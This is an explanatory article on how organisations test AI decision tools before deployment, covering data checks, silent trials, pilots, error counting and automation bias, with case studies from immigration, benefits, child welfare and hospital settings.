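# Human Review of AI Decision Tools Before Deployment: Checking Data and Comparing Outputs with Human Judgement

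## What the testing period is and what people check in it

Governments, hospitals and employers use software to help decide cases about people, such as who gets a visa, whose benefit claim needs a closer look, or which patient a specialist should see first. A decision tool is any software that scores or sorts such cases, or recommends or makes decisions about them, from a short list of if-then rules to a large language model. Organisations usually test a tool before letting it routinely influence decisions. During this testing period, which runs from building or buying the tool to relying on it, people check the data the tool uses and compare its outputs with human judgements. Many of the published methods come from medicine, though immigration and benefits departments have also described some of their checks.

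### One application, four stages

Ruth Hale, an invented applicant, is 61 and self-employed, with an income that varies. She asks her council for help with the rent. The council has bought a tool that flags applications likely to be ineligible, so that a caseworker can ask for more evidence. Suppose the tool flags Ruth's application even though she is eligible. How the flag affects her depends on what stage the tool has reached when it processes her application.

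If the council decided Ruth's case two years ago, her file may be part of a retrospective test, in which analysts run the tool on past cases and compare its outputs with the recorded decisions. The analysts, and perhaps the supplier, see the flag, but no caseworker acts on it. Ruth has had her money for two years, so only the privacy of her file is at stake for her.

A good result at this stage supports only a limited claim. In *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) set out a three-stage scheme for the ethics committees that review research on people. They hold that work on past data shows only that a system can learn patterns from those data. For example, a team that has trained a model on old student records cannot yet claim that the model helps advisers spot students in trouble. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to assess diagnostic AI,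 gives a practical reason for this caution. A test on stored data can make a tool look much more reliable than it will be in real work, where there are time pressure, missing information and interruptions.

Suppose Ruth's application arrives this morning, during a silent trial (also called shadow mode). The tool scores it and writes the flag to a log that caseworkers cannot open. As long as that restriction holds, the flag still cannot affect Ruth. Her caseworker decides as she would have last year, and an evaluation team later compares her decision with the flag.

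Eto and colleagues define their own middle stage more broadly, allowing advisers to view and rate a model's risk scores, including scores for made-up students, as long as nobody acts on the scores or enters them in an official record. Longo, Merone and colleagues (2026), in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, adopt the same scheme but describe the middle stage as shadow mode on live clinical data. Eto and colleagues would mostly keep the system away from live data at this stage. Both groups place the important boundary at the point where an output can affect a real decision.

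Unlike a silent trial, a pilot shows the tool's flags to one team of caseworkers, including Ruth's. Her caseworker may ask for a year of bank statements, which delays the rent support by three weeks, or may trust the flag and refuse the support. The council accepts this risk because a silent trial cannot show how caseworkers respond to flags. Keeping the pilot small limits how many people a bad tool can hurt, but it does not protect the people in it. According to *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, by the legal charity Public Law Project, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) told MPs that a pilot algorithm for detecting benefit fraud "did not work very well at first" and had needed a test on a small group before wider roll-out.

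In routine use, every caseworker sees the flags and any applicant may get one. Checking continues, but the tool now stays on unless the organisation has a reason to switch it off. Longo and colleagues therefore want the grounds for suspension written down beforehand, such as performance below a set threshold or a confirmed case of harm.

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, follows a similar order: checks on the system itself, a small internal trial, a pilot, then full roll-out. Evaluators report after each round of testing, and managers use the findings to decide whether to continue.

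### Checking what goes in, comparing what comes out

People do two jobs in these stages, one of which is to check the data. Ruth's form has a box for monthly income. Some self-employed applicants enter last month's figure and others enter an average over the year, but the tool treats every entry as a steady wage. An analyst can confirm that the box contains a plausible number, but someone who has handled these forms is needed to recognize that applicants fill in the box in two different ways, so data staff cannot do this job alone.

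The other job is to compare the tool's outputs with human judgement. Testers need a reference standard, which is the answer they treat as correct when they score the tool. It may be the decision on file, a new opinion from an experienced caseworker, or the verdict of a panel.

Longo and colleagues divide the work by profession. Surgeons and radiologists label the images, define what counts as a right answer and judge whether the outputs make anatomical sense. Engineers check data quality, and machine-learning scientists choose the performance measures. Canada's immigration department (IRCC) has different professionals check the rules in its tools, according to its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. Lawyers assess the rules against the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and policy experts check them against the government's standards for automated systems.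 Migration officers assess whether the rules fit the immigration programme's requirements, and data analysts verify that they group applications sensibly. Reading a rule does not show how often it goes wrong, so the department also routinely compares results with applications that received a full human review.

In 2018, Canada's immigration department (IRCC) began a pilot that sorted online visitor-visa applications from China and India. Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada’s Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, reconstructed the project from documents and interviews with officials. Staff drew training data from applications made between 2015 and 2017, reviewed them for quality and completeness, and left out the poor ones. They built hundreds of models before choosing one. Visa officers reviewed and approved the rules for the simplest cases. The National Research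 Council then assessed the method from outside the department and called it "excellent". Nalbandian is sceptical of this assessment because the council is also a government body, so the state was in effect assessing itself. Finally, a Director General gave formal approval and became the decision-maker of record for every eligibility approval the system issued.

That last arrangement has merit because one official was accountable for the tool, but it leaves open what evidence would have made the official refuse. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a medical review, proposes an explicit choice to expand, revise or stop, with the evidence needed for expansion fixed in advance. Fixing it in advance matters because a manager who has already paid for a tool and seen its results can usually find some threshold that it passes.

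### Judging the tool and judging the case

Human review can serve two purposes, which organisations often describe in the same words. In evaluation review, people examine cases to learn how often the tool is wrong. In case review, a person checks one case while the tool is in use, to keep an error from reaching the applicant.

The Canadian pilot clearly separated testing the system from ordinary casework. Officers' rules first picked out complex applications for ordinary handling. A model then sorted the rest into three tiers. The system automatically approved eligibility in the simplest tier, while an officer did the security checks and made the final decision. Each day, 10% of these approvals also went to officers who judged eligibility afresh, without knowing that the system had already approved it. Nalbandian reports that officers and the system agreed in 99% of these cases up to February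 2020. In ordinary casework, however, the department told officers not to revisit the system's eligibility decision unless something relevant came up while they checked the passport or the applicant's background.

The 99% figure is evidence about the tool, as judged by officers working blind. It doesn't show that officers would catch the other 1%. Among 10,000 automatic approvals, an officer would have decided about 100 differently, and about 90 of those would fall outside the daily sample, where nobody was checking eligibility. The instruction was understandable, since repeating every check would have cancelled the saving, but it meant that the final human decision added little protection on eligibility. These models are still in use. IRCC's 2025 briefing note, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, says that the department added a third model for all other countries in January 2022,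 and that none of its AI tools can refuse an application or recommend refusal.

A person can be good at reviewing individual cases and poor at reviewing the tool. Once the tool is in routine use, Ruth's caseworker opens the flagged file, reads the bank statements, sees that Ruth qualifies and pays her. Over the year she corrects all sixty mistaken flags she receives. If asked about the tool, she may say that it works well enough. She does not know which cases it should have flagged but didn't, and she has not noticed that the mistaken flags fall mostly on older self-employed people, because those flags reached her one at a time, mixed in with correct ones.

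DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of a tool already in live use, describes something similar. The model is used to detect possible fraud in requests for advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit. In the year to March 2025, the model was 2.8 times as likely to refer a claimant aged 55 to 65 as one aged 35 to 44. Yet when staff examined the referrals, they were only 0.58 times as likely to refuse payment to the older group as to the younger one. DWP calls the human decision in each case its "ultimate safeguard", and it may well have protected an honest 60-year-old from a wrongful refusal, though after a short delay. But staff could have decided every case correctly without anyone seeing the pattern, which was found only by counting the whole year's referrals. DWP now plans to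 retrain the model.

An analyst may measure a tool's error rate very precisely in a silent trial without correcting any applicant's case. If she were working as a caseworker, with forty files waiting and the tool's flag on the screen, she might start to follow the flag even when the evidence in front of her contradicted it. Researchers call this tendency automation bias.

### Counting the errors

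In evaluation review, people need a way to count the tool's results. Suppose the council's silent trial covers 1,000 applications. The tool flags 120 of them, and careful checking afterwards finds that 100 of the 1,000 are ineligible.

| | Ineligible | Eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 (correct flags) | 60 (false positives) | 120 |
| Not flagged | 40 (false negatives) | 840 (correctly left alone) | 880 |
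| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a flag on an eligible case, and Ruth's is one of the 60 false positives here. A false negative is an ineligible case that the tool missed. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 60 out of 120, or 50%. Recall is the share of ineligible cases that the tool caught, here 60 out of 100, or 60%.

The tool gave the right result in 900 of the 1,000 cases, but a tool that never flagged anybody would do equally well, because 900 of the applicants were eligible. Raising recall also usually lowers precision. If the council lowered the threshold so that the tool flagged 300 applications, including 90 of the ineligible ones, recall would rise to 90% but precision would fall to 30%, and 210 people would be in Ruth's position instead of 60. Statistics cannot show which threshold is better, because that depends on how bad a wrongly delayed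 rent payment is compared with a wrongly paid one.

Ordinary case review fills in only the top row of this table. Caseworkers open the 120 flagged files, but the 40 missed cases are among the 880 files they have no reason to examine. Once a tool is running, staff can therefore measure precision with almost no extra work, but they must also review unflagged cases to measure recall. DWP does some of that work by sending staff a random sample of advances that the model rated low-risk. Staff do not see the rating and are not told that the model made a referral. The department finds fraud 2.9 times as often among the flagged advances as in its random comparison sample. The model therefore does better than chance, but this ratio is not enough to calculate its precision, because it would be 2.9 whether the fraud rates were 58% and 20% or 2.9% and 1%.

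Evaluators can also easily confuse the share of decisions that are wrong with the number of people wronged. The UK guidance gives the example of an invented grant scheme where some officers see an AI tool's fraud flags and others do not. Each group handles about 20,000 applications. Officers with the tool reject 10%, and the others reject 5%. The evaluators cannot directly observe which rejections were right, so they use successful appeals as an indirect sign of false positives, and the rate is the same in both groups. The guidance concludes that the extra rejections "did not come at the cost of rejecting more legitimate applications". But the same rate implies the opposite, because the guidance defines it as a share of rejected applications. If 4% of rejections are overturned on appeal in both groups, that is 40 people out of 1,000 without the tool and 80 out of 2,000 with it. The rejections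 are no less accurate on average, but twice as many eligible people are rejected.

Another weakness of appeals is that an eligible person who never appeals counts as rightly rejected. DWP's measure has a similar weakness, because it counts a flag as correct when a member of staff refuses the payment. If Ruth's caseworker had wrongly refused her, she would have counted as a correct flag instead of a false positive, and the caseworker's mistake would have raised the tool's precision. The risk grows once caseworkers can see the flags, because the flags may influence the judgement that is supposed to test the tool. Agreement between people and a tool can mean that both are right, that both make the same mistake, or that one is following the other. Anyone who relies on such a test therefore has to establish when human review in testing gives good reason to trust a tool.

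## Checking the collected data

Faults in the files the council runs the tool on can spoil the comparison between the tool's flags and caseworkers' judgements. *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019), a guide from GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, tells auditors to check whether data are accurate, complete and applicable to the audit's purpose. Auditors judge the data for that purpose only, so a file good enough for counting last year's claims may be too poor for testing a tool that flags individual people.

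### Comparing records with their sources

An analyst first runs simple computer tests to find blank fields, duplicate records and impossible dates, and compares the number of records with the organisation's own total. These tests would catch a birth year of 2031, but not if a clerk had typed Ruth's as 1956 instead of 1965, because both years are plausible. Someone therefore also has to check her record against her form.

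GAO calls this tracing. Tracing from the database back to the forms finds wrong entries and cases that don't belong in the database, while tracing from the forms to the database finds applications that nobody entered. If applicants type straight into a website, there may be no separate form to trace, and the reviewer has to rely more on the computer tests. A record can also match its form but be out of date. If Ruth's rent rose in May, a form from January no longer shows her current rent, so the reviewer compares the date of each entry with the date of the decision.

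Another procedure is re-entry, in which a second person types the same forms without seeing the first version and a computer lists the differences. Re-entry cannot catch a mistake on the form itself, since both typists will copy it. The kind of error matters as well as the number. *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* (2012) reports six errors among 1,100 values that staff had entered by hand from lung tests at a hospital. One was a wrong height, but two were wrong patient record numbers, which could attach one person's results to someone else's file.

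Reviewers can't trace every file, so they estimate the error rate from a random sample. Suppose a reviewer checks the income entry in 300 records and finds 6 wrong. The error rate in the sample is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%. If the true rate were 0.7%, only about 2.5% of samples this size would contain six or more errors, and if it were 4.3%, only about 2.5% would contain six or fewer. For a council with 20,000 files, that interval means about 140 to 860 files with the wrong income. Even if the reviewer had found no errors in the 300 records, the true rate could be around 1%.

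Errors can also be concentrated in one group without the average showing it. Suppose 30 of the 300 sampled applicants are self-employed and five of the six errors are in their records. The error rate is then about 17% for the self-employed and 0.4% for everybody else. With only 30 records, the 17% is very rough (interval about 6% to 35%), so the reviewer should draw a separate, larger sample of self-employed applicants before deciding how bad the problem is.

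Errors clustered in much the same way in a research project whose staff entered their data twice at four sites. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* (2018) gives the error rates before correction:

| Site | Entries | Wrong entries | People with at least one wrong entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangassa | 1,505,300 | 1.5% | 44% |
| Dioro | 1,058,853 | 2.1% | 44% |
| Gambissara | 1,432,503 | 0.015% | 8% |
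| Madina Fall | 1,475,704 | 0.027% | 17% |

Across all four sites, 0.8% of entries were wrong, but 99% of the errors came from Dangassa and Dioro, which made less than half of the entries. The last column also shows why a reviewer should state whether she is counting entries or people. Staff at Dioro made about 690 entries for each person, so an error rate of 2% per entry still left almost half of the people there with an error in their records.

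### Meaning and timing

An entry can match its source exactly and still mislead. To find such cases, a reviewer traces one record from the form to the number the tool uses, because each step can look correct when checked separately. For example, suppose someone named Ruth earned £1,400 in March, a good month, and wrote that on her form. The database stores £1,400, and a program multiplies it by twelve to give the tool an annual income of £16,800, although Ruth earns about £11,000 a year.

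Hospital diagnosis codes can mislead in a similar way. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (2025) explains that coders typically enter them for reimbursement, after the patient has gone home. A code may stand for a condition that doctors considered before settling on another, and an emergency record may include only the complaint that brought the patient in, so a patient with no diabetes code in that record may still have diabetes. The people who run the data system usually know about these practices. GAO suggests asking them whether the definition of a field has changed, whether the system overwrites old values, and whether performance targets could influence what staff enter.

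Overwriting matters because a test on past cases should use only what people knew at the time. Leakage occurs when a tool receives information that nobody would have had when making the decision. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (2025) describes this problem in models that predict events during a hospital stay from diagnostic codes that coders finalise only after the stay ends. For example, a model given the code for brain death can easily predict that the patient will die. Two hospital datasets that researchers use, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, carry explicit warnings against using the codes this way.

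Once someone has spotted a leaking field, they can delete it. Leakage through the choice of records is harder to see, because every field may be legitimate. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for running researchers' models inside Stanford's live patient records. It warns of faulty cohort design, in which researchers choose the test cases using exclusion rules that they could apply only after the moment of prediction. Suppose the council's analyst leaves out applications that people later withdrew, since those never got a decision. When Ruth's application arrives, nobody knows whether she will withdraw it, so the live tool has to score it. If the withdrawn applications tend to be the muddled ones, the analyst has removed many of the hardest cases from the test.

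Corbin and colleagues say that the fault is common in case-control designs, where researchers select cases by their known outcome. This can distort a result even when the selection is otherwise fair. In the council's silent trial, where 900 of the 1,000 applications were eligible, the tool's precision was 50%. If the analyst had tested it on the 100 ineligible applications and a random 100 of the eligible ones, it would still have made its 60 correct flags but only about 7 mistaken ones, and its precision would have been about 90%. An analyst who knows the real share of ineligible applications can correct for this, but not for the withdrawn applications, because she has no results for them.

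To prevent both kinds of leakage, a reviewer can write beside every field and selection rule the date the information first existed, and rebuild a few files as they stood on decision day. But the live system may not supply everything that the stored copy contains. Corbin and colleagues silently ran twelve models that predicted whether a laboratory test would come back abnormal. They measured each model's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random abnormal case above a random normal one (0.5 is guessing). All twelve did worse on live orders than on stored ones. The largest fall was for sodium, from 0.79 to 0.71. Corbin and colleagues suggest three possible causes but did not separate their effects. The data may have changed over time, fields that seemed available in the research copy may not have been available live, and the matching between the two systems may have been imperfect.

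### Which cases, and whose labels

A reviewer also has to check whether the test cases resemble the ones the tool will handle. She can compare the test files with last month's applications, looking at the spread of ages, types of work and languages, and at the share of blanks and zeros in each field. In Corbin and colleagues' data, patients who had a magnesium test averaged 53 years old in the stored sample and 62 in the live one. Such a gap is a good reason to score the model separately for older patients, though it doesn't prove that the model will fail on them.

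The reviewer also needs to know who assigned the labels and by what rule. Labels are the answers attached to past cases, which developers use to train a tool and testers use to score it. One check is to have two experienced caseworkers label the same 100 files without seeing each other's answers or the tool's. Where they differ, the reviewer asks each how they read the rule. Frequent disagreement often means the rule is vague. If the two agree, they are probably applying the same rule, though it may be a bad one.

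Sometimes a more direct measurement is available. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* (2024) compares labels based on diagnosis codes with labels based on laboratory results, which it treats as correct, for seven conditions and about 244,000 hospital admissions. A laboratory result can show low sodium even if nobody entered the diagnosis code. Laboratory labels may also be more stable. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), researchers found that predicted risks drifted away from actual frequencies for delirium and sepsis, which they had labelled from discharge codes. They suspect that the labels partly caused the drift, because hospitals change their coding policies more readily than doctors change a definition based on blood tests, but they did not analyse the cause thoroughly.

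### Data cascades

These checks are tedious, and developers often skip them. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people building AI for fields such as health, farming and credit in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. They used the term "data cascades" for data problems that compound and cause damage later. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade and 45.3% had experienced two or more.

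The most common trigger, which 54.7% reported, was using a model built on clean data in real-world conditions. Some eye-disease models, for instance, failed when small specks of dust appeared on the images. Developers' lack of expertise in the field caused problems for 43.4%. Conflicting incentives affected 32.1%, often because developers had added data collection to the work of nurses or wildlife patrollers without paying them properly for it, and missing documentation affected 20.8%. The slowest cascades took two or three years to become apparent.

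The researchers found interviewees through professional networks and personal contacts, and relied on what the interviewees said about their own projects. The 92% is therefore the share of these people who recalled a cascade, not a failure rate for AI projects. The study is more useful for its account of causes, since an early check could have caught many of the faults.

Five years later, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations, many of them working on self-driving vehicles, for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*. The interviewees still relied on people to inspect data and still could not inspect all of it. One engineer explained that automated checks would miss a lane marking in the wrong place, and that his team could not check every marking. Instead, they trained a model on the labelled data, ran it on the same data,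 and reworked the sequences where its output differed most from the labels.

Using a model to check labels finds mistakes on a scale no human team could match, but the model has learned from labels of the same kind, so it misses errors that are common in them. If the council's clerks have always recorded a good month's earnings as a steady wage, a model trained on their entries will not flag those entries. Gopinath and colleagues also found that teams were responsible for particular sources, models or checks, but nobody was responsible for the whole chain. A defect could therefore pass through several stages that each looked correct, as the error in Ruth's income did.

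### Whether staff notice a bad score

The person handling the case is the last person who can catch bad data that get through these checks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) is a rare study of whether this happens in a real service. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score for its child-welfare hotline, where call workers decide whether a report of neglect or abuse needs an investigation. The tool used county records to estimate each child's risk of being removed from home and of being reported again, and showed the worker the highest of these scores on a scale of 1 to 20. If any child's removal score was 18 or higher, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation.

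Live database queries were later found to have been returning false zeros for some of the tool's inputs. Range tests are poor at catching this kind of fault because zero is a normal value for inputs such as the number of earlier reports. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores workers saw with scores recalculated afterwards. Their data ran from January 2015 to December 2017 and covered 11,802 calls and 27,575 records of individual children, after they removed calls where the worker had no choice. Most of the scores workers saw were equal or close to the recalculated ones.

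Workers investigated 66% of the calls that the tool had marked as needing a supervisor's approval to close, and 57% of those that should not have been marked. They adjusted more sharply for scores that were too low. Of the calls shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. The workers' extra concern seems to have been justified, because more than half of the investigated calls with too low a score led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. Scores that were too high showed no such clear pattern outside the top band.

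So workers did not follow the score blindly, but it is less certain whether they noticed that particular scores were wrong. Workers who relied mainly on the call and the family's history, and gave the score a little weight, would have produced much the same figures without suspecting a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that workers might have detected the glitch if the screen had shown the tool's inputs, but might equally have trusted those inputs and stopped looking at the original records.

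The workers could also open the county's records, where the correct history was still visible, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that both probably helped, but they were studying past decisions, so they could not vary either factor. Ruth's caseworker might do worse if her only source were the wrong income figure that the tool had used, or if she had never decided a case without a flag on the screen.

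### What the records leave out

The checks so far all start from an existing record. Suppose Ruth's neighbour is entitled to help but never applied, because the form is online and she has no computer. Tracing will not find her because she never submitted a form. Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed someone who had built a model to predict where poachers would strike. Patrollers disputed its predictions, and the team then learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the model's data. The council could look for such gaps by comparing its applicants with an outside estimate of how many people in each area qualify, or by asking local advice centres whom they see struggling with the form.

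A file may also be an accurate record of an unfair decision. If caseworkers used to demand more proof from self-employed applicants than from others, they will have found more of the self-employed ineligible, and the files will accurately show that higher rate. Another interviewee, who worked on insurance claims, estimated that 10–15% of past decisions to accept or refuse a claim were wrong, with no way to correct them. A later section discusses how far past decisions can serve as a yardstick.

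Finally, a field can stand in for a trait that the tool is not supposed to use. A postcode, for example, may closely track ethnicity. Allegheny's tool relied partly on families' earlier contact with public services, and De-Arteaga and colleagues are concerned that this could count against people who had sought government help. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* asks outside reviewers to consider bias and poor representation in training data, though they may work from the department's documents without reproducing its results. To test for a stand-in, an analyst needs to know the protected trait for at least a sample of applicants, and the council may never have asked for it.

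## Trials in which the tool's outputs are hidden from decision-makers

Once the council trusts its records, it can compare the tool's flags with its caseworkers' judgements. The comparison means little if the caseworkers have already seen the flags. Suppose that, without seeing them, caseworkers reach the same result as the tool in 850 of 1,000 applications. If the council then shows them the flags and they switch to the tool's result in half of the other 150, agreement rises from 85% to 92.5%, though the tool has not improved. Agreement would reach 100% if caseworkers copied the tool without opening a file.

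A visible output can also change the outcome that testers planned to check it against. If a nurse sees an alarm and treats the patient in time to prevent a collapse, the records will show a false alarm.

### How strongly people follow a visible output

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people online and asked them to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. They showed a computer model's risk score to a randomly chosen group. Even with the score, this group predicted less accurately than the model alone. Participants were also poor at judging how accurate they or the model had been. Using the score led people to give higher estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. The participants were members of the public, and a judge might react differently.

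A tool's suggestions can sway professionals too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating that was presented as an AI system's but had been chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Every radiologist saw suggestions, so the study can't show how well they would have done unaided. But a hospital that tested the supposed AI against these radiologists' ratings would probably have counted many of its mistakes as correct.

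Training does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. They worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. The advice was sound in every case for one randomly chosen group, and contained deliberate errors in three cases for the other. The doctors given flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. The errors may not explain the whole gap, because doctors who ignored them still got no help with those three cases.

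So a tester who wants an independent judgement has to collect it before the person sees the output.

### Running a silent trial

McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, introduce CANAIRI, an international group developing guidance on silent trials in healthcare. They think hospitals run too few of these trials and use them too narrowly. Besides measuring accuracy, a team could use a silent trial to choose the threshold for a flag, check whether the tool is fair to local patients, or find out whether it fits into the working day.

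*How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) gives a detailed plan for a trial of a model that estimates the risk that a child in intensive care will deteriorate. The trial would run for six months on a 42-bed unit in Toronto that admits about 200 patients a month, so staff could assess up to 1,200 children.

The team first freezes the tool's version, including the threshold and the programs that prepare the data. If the supplier updates the tool partway through the trial, the log will contain outputs from two different versions. The team may repair a fault, but it then needs new cases to test the repaired version.

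Next, engineers connect the tool to live data. Tonekaboni and colleagues replay old recordings through the new connection and compare the results with those of an existing program, to tell faults in the connection from changes in the patients. They also log breakdowns and measure delays. In their test, the typical delay was 4.61 seconds, but one message in ten took more than 64 seconds. A delay of a minute might matter for a child whose heart is failing, though it wouldn't for Ruth's rent.

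The tool writes every output to a hidden log, with the time and the inputs it used. Hiding the score isn't always enough, because if a council's computer moves flagged applications to the top of the queue, caseworkers will soon work out which ones were flagged.

During the trial, staff decide cases as usual, and the team records their decisions and what happens later. This was harder for Tonekaboni and colleagues because hospitals don't record "deterioration" as such. They had trained their model on cardiac arrests, which are only one way a child can get worse. They therefore planned to recruit trainee doctors who work on the unit but would not be responsible for the patients' care while taking part. Each trainee would go to a bed, scan a code and enter her own estimate of the child's risk before the tablet showed the model's estimates over time. She would then move the model's latest estimate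 to where she thought it belonged and type her reasons.

The clinician records an estimate before she sees the model's output and a corrected value afterwards, so the team can measure how far the output changed her mind. But Tonekaboni and colleagues plan to track the model's performance against the corrected value, which the output may have influenced. Her first estimate is a safer standard, though it may not be fully independent either if she saw the same child's risk line the day before.

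When the log is complete, reviewers go through the disagreements. A high score for a child who never deteriorated may be a false alarm, or the doctors may have spotted the danger themselves and prevented it. Even with the model's output hidden, reviewers may not be able to tell the two apart from the usual records, which is one reason for collecting the trainees' notes. Reviewers should also read some cases where the person and the tool agreed, since both can make the same mistake.

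Before the trial begins, the team should set the number of flags the tool must make before the trial ends. If the council instead watches the results daily and stops after a good week, it will overestimate the tool's precision. If half of 30 flags are correct, the margin of error on that precision is about 18 percentage points. With 120 flags, it is about 9.

Other rules stop the trial early, for instance if caseworkers gain access to the log or if the tool flags far more cases than expected. The plan also has to cover what happens when a researcher sees a warning about a patient whose doctors seem not to have noticed anything. If the researcher tells them, that patient's case must be left out of the comparison. If the plan forbids this, someone must justify that rule to an ethics committee before the trial starts.

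### A kidney model that failed its silent trial

In some babies, a kidney swells because urine does not drain properly. Many recover without treatment, but others need surgery, and it can take years of scans and sometimes painful tests to find out which ones do. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts from an ultrasound scan whether a kidney is obstructed. A kidney counted as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery for it.

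On a random fifth of the original scans, the model had an AUC of 0.90. AUC is the same measure as the AUROC that Corbin and colleagues used at Stanford. An AUC of 0.90 means that, given one obstructed and one unobstructed kidney, the model scored the obstructed one higher about nine times in ten. Ties count as half, so a model that gives every kidney the same score has an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing.

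AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the team also had to choose a threshold for calling a kidney obstructed. They set it to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, because they considered a missed obstruction particularly harmful. From August to December 2020, doctors treated children as usual while a separate research team recorded the model's predictions.

The AUC fell to 0.50. The model classified all 523 kidneys as obstructed, so its sensitivity (recall) was 100%, but its specificity, the share of unobstructed kidneys it classified correctly, was 0%. The confidence interval for the AUC ran from 0.50 to 0.50. Random scores would have given a wider interval, so the model probably gave almost every kidney the same score.

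Kwong and colleagues suspected three causes. Children in the silent trial were younger than those in the training data, at 35 weeks on average against 61. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. And the new images looked different, because the original ones were processed JPEG files while the new ones were PNG files. The team tested these explanations by changing the model and the data:

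| Version of the model | Test data | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Held-back original scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Same, with all ages set to zero | First silent trial | 0.57 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Same, with all sides set to zero | First silent trial | 0.54 | 100% | 0.5% |
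| Image format corrected, age and side added | First silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Image format corrected, images only | First silent trial | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Retrained, age and side added | Second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |
| Retrained, images only | Second silent trial | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

Saving the new images as JPEG files and loading them again restored most of the lost performance. Age and side made almost no difference once the format was right. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, attribute the failure to all three changes and suggest that comparing the two groups of patients beforehand could have saved time. But that comparison would have shown the differences in age and side, which hardly mattered. Finding the format change would have required comparing the image files.

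The team had used the first silent trial to find the fault, so that trial could no longer fairly test the repair. They retrained the model on the original and first-trial data and ran a second silent trial on 711 new kidney scans, 75 of which showed obstructed kidneys. The AUC of 0.91 suggests a full recovery, but most flags would still be wrong. At the chosen threshold, the version with age and side would flag about 73 of the obstructed kidneys and about 293 others, so only about one flag in five would be correct. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to another scan, but not if it leads straight to surgery.

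Kwong and colleagues also checked sensitivity separately in groups of patients and were reassured that it was above 90% in each. For girls it was 100%, but the second trial included only six obstructed kidneys in girls, so the true figure could be as low as about 54%.

A stopping rule might have caught the original fault sooner. Based on its earlier results, the model should have flagged fewer than half of the kidneys as obstructed, so there was good reason to look at the images after it flagged all of the first 30 or so.

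### Two recent trials in British hospitals

In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts after one day whether a heart patient will stay for more than three days. They ran it silently on 1,052 admissions at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, from January to June 2024. Length of stay suits a silent trial well because the actual length is known within days or weeks and nobody has to judge it.

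The model, a random forest that combines many decision trees, was right 88% of the time on past cases and 77.6% of the time in the silent trial. Rigny and colleagues call the two results consistent, which seems generous, since the errors rose from 12 in every 100 patients to about 22. They also report that their models outperform clinicians, but this comes from a separate exercise in which six clinicians and a language model predicted the length of stay for 50 test patients. The clinicians made no predictions for the 1,052 live admissions in the silent trial, so it does not show whether the random forest would beat them on the ward.

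Hospitals in Greater Manchester already had a tool that looks for 124 kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays, and they used a silent trial to choose which of these should move an X-ray up the queue as a possible lung cancer. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran the tool on 13,802 X-rays requested by family doctors in June and July 2024, without showing its outputs to staff. They also ran it on X-rays from 1,282 past patients known to have lung cancer.

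| Findings that trigger priority | Past cancers caught | Current X-rays moved up the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 (chosen) | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

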